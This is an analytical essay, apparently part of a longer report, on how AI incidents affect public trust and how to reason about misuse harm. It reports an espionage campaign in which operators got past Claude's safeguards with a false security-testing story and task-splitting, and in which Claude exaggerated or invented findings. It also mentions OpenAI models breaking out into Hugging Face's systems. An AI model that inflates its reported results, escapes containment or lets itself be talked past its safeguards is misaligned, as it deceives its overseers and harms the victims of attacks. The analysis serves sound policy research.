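The second experiment also measured how likely people thought AIs were to do good, and the average fell only from 4.95 to 4.73. Going by the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, although Manoli and colleagues report it as highly significant. As is common in this kind of research, participants read a single invented story and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts a week.

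### From one failed system to the next

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines mistakes rather than deliberate wrongdoing. It reports 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants in total. In the first study, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

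On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was 0.36 standard deviations, so the average participant in the algorithm group gave a higher rating than about 64% of the other group. It was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology, and it reached about 0.65 standard deviations in the other main studies.

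Longoni and colleagues also think people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person fell from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. The description more or less told people not to generalise, but the result still suggests that people would generalise less from one company's AI to another's if they knew how differently the companies built them.

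In another study, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Participants were then judging a human decision, so the result doesn't show that human oversight makes people more forgiving of a failed algorithm.

None of the studies described in the paper included a control group that read about no failure. Participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than people, in which case some of the gap isn't spillover. Longoni and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the information about different contractors, but a control group would have settled the question more directly.

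People who read about a failed algorithm also said they were less willing to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate, by between 0.27 and 0.55 standard deviations. The largest effect was on trust in the police. Participants read about a police department whose algorithm or employee had failed to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in a second department on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 2.52 if the second department used an algorithm and 4.02 if it employed a person.

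### User, builder or system

A person can misuse an AI system, as the people who asked Grok for child sexual abuse material did. Someone who builds a system can act wrongly, as Meta's reviewers did when they approved romantic chats with minors. A system can also misbehave without anyone telling it to. Manoli and colleagues tested only a system that misbehaved by itself. Longoni and colleagues compared systems that made mistakes with people who were doing the work themselves, not using or building AI.

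One of their smaller studies comes closest to testing how people react to a technology's developer. They told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, then asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. If this holds for AI companies, a scandal will damage the rest of the industry less when the public sees it as one company's failure than when it sees a failure of AI. xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok may have helped its competitors in this way.

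Studies differ on whether people blame AI more or less than humans. Manoli and colleagues cite a study of 513 people who blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a decision that caused harm, and another of 248 people who consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself.

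Real incidents often involve more than one kind of wrongdoer. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out by themselves, but OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. Researchers could separate people's reactions to each kind of wrongdoer by giving three groups stories about the same harm, with a customer, an engineer or the model itself as the culprit. A fourth group would read no story. Researchers could then ask all four groups about another company's AI.

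### Polls before and after the July attack

Two Reuters/Ipsos polls give the best comparison of opinion before and after the attack. In the six days to 5 October 2026, about 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future. According to UDN's *對AI疑慮升高* (2026), this was close to the result in August 2025, eleven months before the attack. The October poll had a margin of error of 2 percentage points, so a large rise should have been visible.

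Based on the experiments, the change should have been much bigger. If this worry follows a bell curve and every voter had reacted to the attack as strongly as participants reacted to Ezal's sabotage, agreement would have risen from about 62% to about 87%. Many voters probably never heard of the attack, and others already thought AI was dangerous. Some may have reacted strongly in July but stopped thinking about it by October. The experiments also compared people who had just read about sabotage with people who had just read about a well-behaved assistant, whereas most voters had been hearing bad news about AI for years.

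Stable totals could also hide changes that cancel out. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. An incident could alarm Democrats while President Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax" reassured Republicans.

In the same polls, the share of people who said the US government should not use AI to choose military targets did rise, from 49% to 57%. The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic is a more likely cause than the attack on Hugging Face, because the dispute was about military use. If the 2025 figure covered all adults and the later one covered only registered voters, part of the rise may come from that difference.

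Opinion of AI was also getting worse before July. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that views were souring. *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin's (2026) study for the polling company Morning Consult, found that trust in the industry had peaked in October 2025. A poll that found less trust in autumn 2026 than a year earlier could therefore reflect a decline that began before July. Worry about jobs is another possible cause. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults, including on how AI affects jobs, and 84% of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI a threat to American workers.

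Other polls from that autumn found a lot of worry but can't show whether incidents caused it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Linking the hacking figure to the summer's break-ins would require answers to the same question from before July.

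The longest series of surveys, by the Pew Research Center, suggests that scandals aren't the main influence on opinion. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so much of the increase may have come from people noticing what AI could do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026) puts Pew's recent figure at 52% again, with only 9% of Americans more excited than concerned.

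An AI incident could still turn the public against the technology. IPS Journal points out that public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led Germany to close all its nuclear power plants. Fukushima was a widely known catastrophe, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face did no harm that most people would have noticed.

Pollsters could measure the effect of the next incident more precisely if a survey was already running when the news broke. They could compare people who answered in the two days before the news with people who answered in the two days after, which would leave little time for other events to affect the results. With 1,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a change of about six percentage points but would probably miss a change of two or three.

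Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Laughlin found that reported use kept rising after trust in the industry began to fall. The participants who told Longoni and colleagues they were less likely to apply for benefits might still have applied if they had needed the money.

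## What a few bad actors justify concluding about a technology

In experiments, people who read about one AI's sabotage trusted other AIs less. Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on what people are judging. A bad actor is someone who knowingly misuses a technology or knowingly acts wrongly while building it. People may treat such a person's act as evidence about everyone else in the field, the company involved, or the technology itself, and each of these judgements needs different evidence.

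### People, company and technology

If xAI is right that an employee changed Grok without authorisation in February 2025, the incident is almost no evidence about the character of that employee's colleagues, but it is good evidence that the company's controls were weak. Any conclusion about AI itself depends on how much harm someone can do by secretly editing a chatbot that millions of people use.

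Finding a few wrongdoers in a large group is little evidence about the other members, because large groups nearly always contain some. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one employee commits a breach that year is 39%, even though almost everyone is honest. If the company had caught three wrongdoers and missed another 57, about 99% of its staff would still be innocent.

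Wrongdoing by a few people supports a broader conclusion more strongly when it needed other people's cooperation. Several reviewers approved Meta's rules on romantic chats with minors, so the rules are evidence about more people than whoever wrote them.

### How much harm a few people can do

For the technology, a better measure than the number of bad actors is the harm they can be expected to do with it:

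expected harm = users × share who misuse it × harm per misuser

Suppose a technology has a million users. If 1,000 of them misuse it and each does 10 units of harm, the total is 10,000 units. If only 10 misuse it but each does 5,000 units of harm, the total is 50,000, five times as much. So knowing that only a tiny minority misuse AI is not very reassuring unless one also knows how much harm each of them can do.

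Some of this harm would have happened without the technology, and the technology also has benefits. The table continues the example with more invented numbers.

| | Many petty misusers | A few dangerous misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers among a million users | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total harm | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm they would have done anyway | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm the technology adds | 1,000 | 45,000 |
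| Benefit to all users | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Benefit minus added harm | 29,000 | −15,000 |

The technology with a few dangerous misusers does more harm than good, but banning it may not be the best response. Suppose a safeguard prevents 60% of the added harm and reduces the benefit to users by 10%. The net benefit rises from −15,000 to 9,000 units. The same safeguard would make things worse for the technology with many petty misusers, because it would prevent 600 units of harm but remove 3,000 units of benefit.

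*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It argues that restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when the possible harm is high, other measures are not enough, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. Sometimes other measures are enough. For example, a person who uses AI to design a toxin still has to make it, so a government can control the ingredients instead of the model.

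Estimating harm per misuser is the hardest part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the harm from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because these factors multiply, AI that raised each by 50% would make the total harm about five times as large.

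Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and compared each with a baseline in which attackers used little or no AI. The AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It appeared to reduce harm from espionage by the most capable states and from ransomware aimed at large companies, possibly because it would get in the way of experts. But that result may partly be an artefact of the method, because most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Human experts assessed only one scenario, and they expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

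Safeguards can also reduce harm without blocking every dangerous request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how much effort a misuser would need to get dangerous help despite a company's defences. If each useful answer takes days to extract, many people will run out of time or give up. The model then compares the resulting annual harm with the harm expected if no AI assistant were available.

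### What the companies' misuse reports show

AI companies publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. The reports contain good evidence about what some misusers did, but much less about how much harm AI added.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which had few attackers and many victims. One criminal operation broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic defines the "uplift" from AI as the extra harm attackers do because they have AI, and tries to judge it from an attack's speed, scale and depth, which are easier to observe than the harm itself. The criminals who attacked the software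 provider appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts, so AI can't account for all the harm they did.

OpenAI's findings from a year earlier look more reassuring. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Most attackers wanted help with work they already did, such as writing phishing emails or fixing code. However, a criminal who learns nothing new may still do twice as much harm by working twice as fast. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's analysts found in November 2026 that attackers mostly exploited known, unfixed weaknesses, but with much greater speed and scale. A lack of new techniques therefore doesn't show that the technology adds little harm.

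AI can also increase the number of capable attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. AI probably added more harm in his case than it would have in a skilled programmer's, because he could have done less without it.

Some misuse does almost no harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no attention. OpenAI still argued that the campaign mattered because of what it revealed about the operators' intentions. That may be right, but OpenAI needs data centres, so it also benefits when the public associates opposition to them with foreign propaganda.

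The companies have published less about benefits. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. This compares the number of uses, not the money stolen or saved. If each scam request helped someone steal $500 and each check saved $100, three checks would not make up for one scam. The ratio is also too favourable because OpenAI misses some scammers, whose requests for a translation or a website look innocent.

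Totals of banned accounts are even less useful as a measure of harm. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times as many. But it also bans accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and one person can open many accounts. The number of bad actors and the harm they did may not have grown nearly as fast.

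### The espionage campaign of 2025

One case shows how the three judgements can differ. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

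The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The campaign is no evidence against Anthropic's employees or ordinary Claude users, because the wrongdoers were spies posing as customers. The evidence about the company's controls is mixed. The attackers used a false story to get past the safeguards, but monitoring eventually detected them, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned their accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic did not say when the attacks began, so readers cannot tell how long detection took.

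The campaign is more worrying as evidence about AI than the number of people involved would suggest. If staff time had been the only limit, handing 80–90% of the work to Claude would have let the same team run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. A well-funded state group could also have attacked some of these targets without AI, using the same freely available hacking tools. Anthropic published no estimate of the damage, so the added harm can't be calculated.

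Counting attack techniques would not have identified this espionage group as unusually dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, compared with an average of 46.8, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It was more dangerous because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

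Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the case. This is a real benefit, but one investigation can't show that it outweighs the harm, and Anthropic earns money from selling the model to potential attackers and defenders alike. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many intrusions Claude helps defenders prevent.

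### What a scandal reveals about a company

A scandal is evidence of poor controls only if it is more likely at a company with poor controls. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of companies have lax controls, and that in a given period a scandal occurs at 60% of lax companies and 20% of sound ones. Among 1,000 companies, 300 are lax and 180 of those have a scandal. Of the 700 sound companies, 140 have one. The probability that a company with a scandal is lax is therefore

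180 / (180 + 140) = 56%

The scandal raises the probability from 30% to 56%, which justifies an inspection but is far from proof. The ratio between the two scandal rates matters more than their size, so rates of 6% and 2% would also give 56%.

Who revealed the scandal also matters. Suppose lax companies voluntarily disclose 10% of their scandals and sound companies disclose 50%. Then 18 of the 180 lax companies with scandals disclose them, as do 70 of the 140 sound ones. A company that disclosed its own scandal has an 18 / 88, or 20%, probability of being lax, which is lower than the 30% from before anyone knew about the scandal. If an outsider reveals it instead, as a reporter did with Meta's rules, the probability is 162 / 232, or 70%.

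This partly protects honest companies from being punished for their honesty, but only if the disclosure is voluntary and unflattering. A company that expects a journalist to publish the story soon has little to lose by announcing it first. A company may also publicise a misuse case because the case makes its model look powerful. If lax companies disclose as readily as sound ones, disclosure is not evidence either way, and the figure returns to 56%.

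Misuse by customers is usually weaker evidence about a company than misconduct by its staff. Almost every developer with a capable and popular model will have some criminal users. If 95% of companies with lax controls and 90% of those with sound ones had such a case, finding one would raise a 30% estimate that a company's controls are lax to only 31%. Outsiders should pay more attention to how quickly the company noticed the misuse and whether the same trick works again.

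A second staff scandal would raise the probability that the company is lax from 56% to 79%, if it were independent of the first and the original rates applied again. A second scandal with the same cause as the first, such as one manager who overrules every reviewer, would raise it less.

### The innocent majority

People who use AI honestly may object to being restricted because of what a few criminals do. The expected-harm calculation measures what happens when a technology is available, not what most of its users deserve. The restrictions that follow from it still affect honest users, even though it doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

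Suppose a filter catches 90% of misusers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else. Among a million users with ten dangerous misusers, it would stop nine and block about 10,000 innocent people. That might be worthwhile if each misuser could do enormous harm, but it would be indefensible as protection against spam. Such mistakes happen in practice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of them.

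A company can reduce the burden by restricting only the most dangerous abilities. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that lets verified security professionals keep using Claude for work that could serve either attack or defence. Honest users still have to prove who they are, but that is a smaller burden than losing the tool. The objection is a good reason to count innocent people's losses when choosing safeguards, but not to ignore harm from a minority.

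### "Every technology is misused"

A few examples of misuse can't show that AI is unusually dangerous, because people also commit fraud by telephone and plan crimes by email. If criminals who lost access to AI would do the same harm with other tools, taking AI away wouldn't reduce that harm.

Technologies differ in how much harm one misuser can do and how much of that harm is new. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) compared models that anyone can download with what people could already do using existing tools. It judged the added risk low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another, so no single verdict on "AI misuse" can be right for both.

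According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. Anyone who claims that AI adds nothing new, or that it adds a great deal, needs that comparison. A comparison made when a model is released can go out of date, because users may later remove the model's protections through further training.

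### Cases that nobody caught

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so the true amount must be larger. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reported on four hacking groups that the security company studied after they left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers. Groups that secured their servers would have been much harder to find.

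Each AI company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that people who misuse AI may use different companies' models at different stages. The groups CrowdStrike studied used both Claude and DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's weights are open, so people can run its models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use.

But selection can also make misuse look worse than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Suppose 1,000 petty misusers each do 10 units of harm and ten dangerous ones each do 5,000. The company catches 100 of the petty misusers and one dangerous one, then publishes only the dangerous case. A reader would think the average misuser does 5,000 units of harm, when the true average is about 59. The reader would also see only 5,000 of the 60,000 units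 of total harm.

Published cases can exaggerate how dangerous a typical misuser is while leaving out most of the harm. They are also a poor guide to trends. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Researchers could get a less biased estimate by starting with victims. They could take a random sample of cyberattacks from police or insurance records and have investigators look for evidence that the attacker used AI. This would still miss attacks that victims never noticed, but it wouldn't depend on which accounts an AI company caught or chose to publicise.

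### Harm without a bad actor

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, which excludes accidents and incompetence, though an AI system can do serious harm through either. Guru and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding tool and unintentionally produces software that can spread between computers. Their risk score adds its components instead of multiplying them, partly so that a case with no harmful intent would not automatically score zero.

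A full estimate therefore needs a second term for accidents. In the example with ten dangerous misusers, suppose each of the million users also has a 1 in 50,000 chance of accidentally causing 1,000 units of harm. That adds an expected 20 accidents and 20,000 units of harm. A perfect system for identifying bad actors would prevent the 50,000 units from misuse but none of the 20,000 from accidents.

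Even this version counts only harm that starts with a user, but the attack on Hugging Face involved no malicious customer. A model with no customers has an expected misuse harm of zero under the formula, yet it can still break into someone's computers. Whether that happens depends on how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model, and honest employees can make mistakes in all of these.
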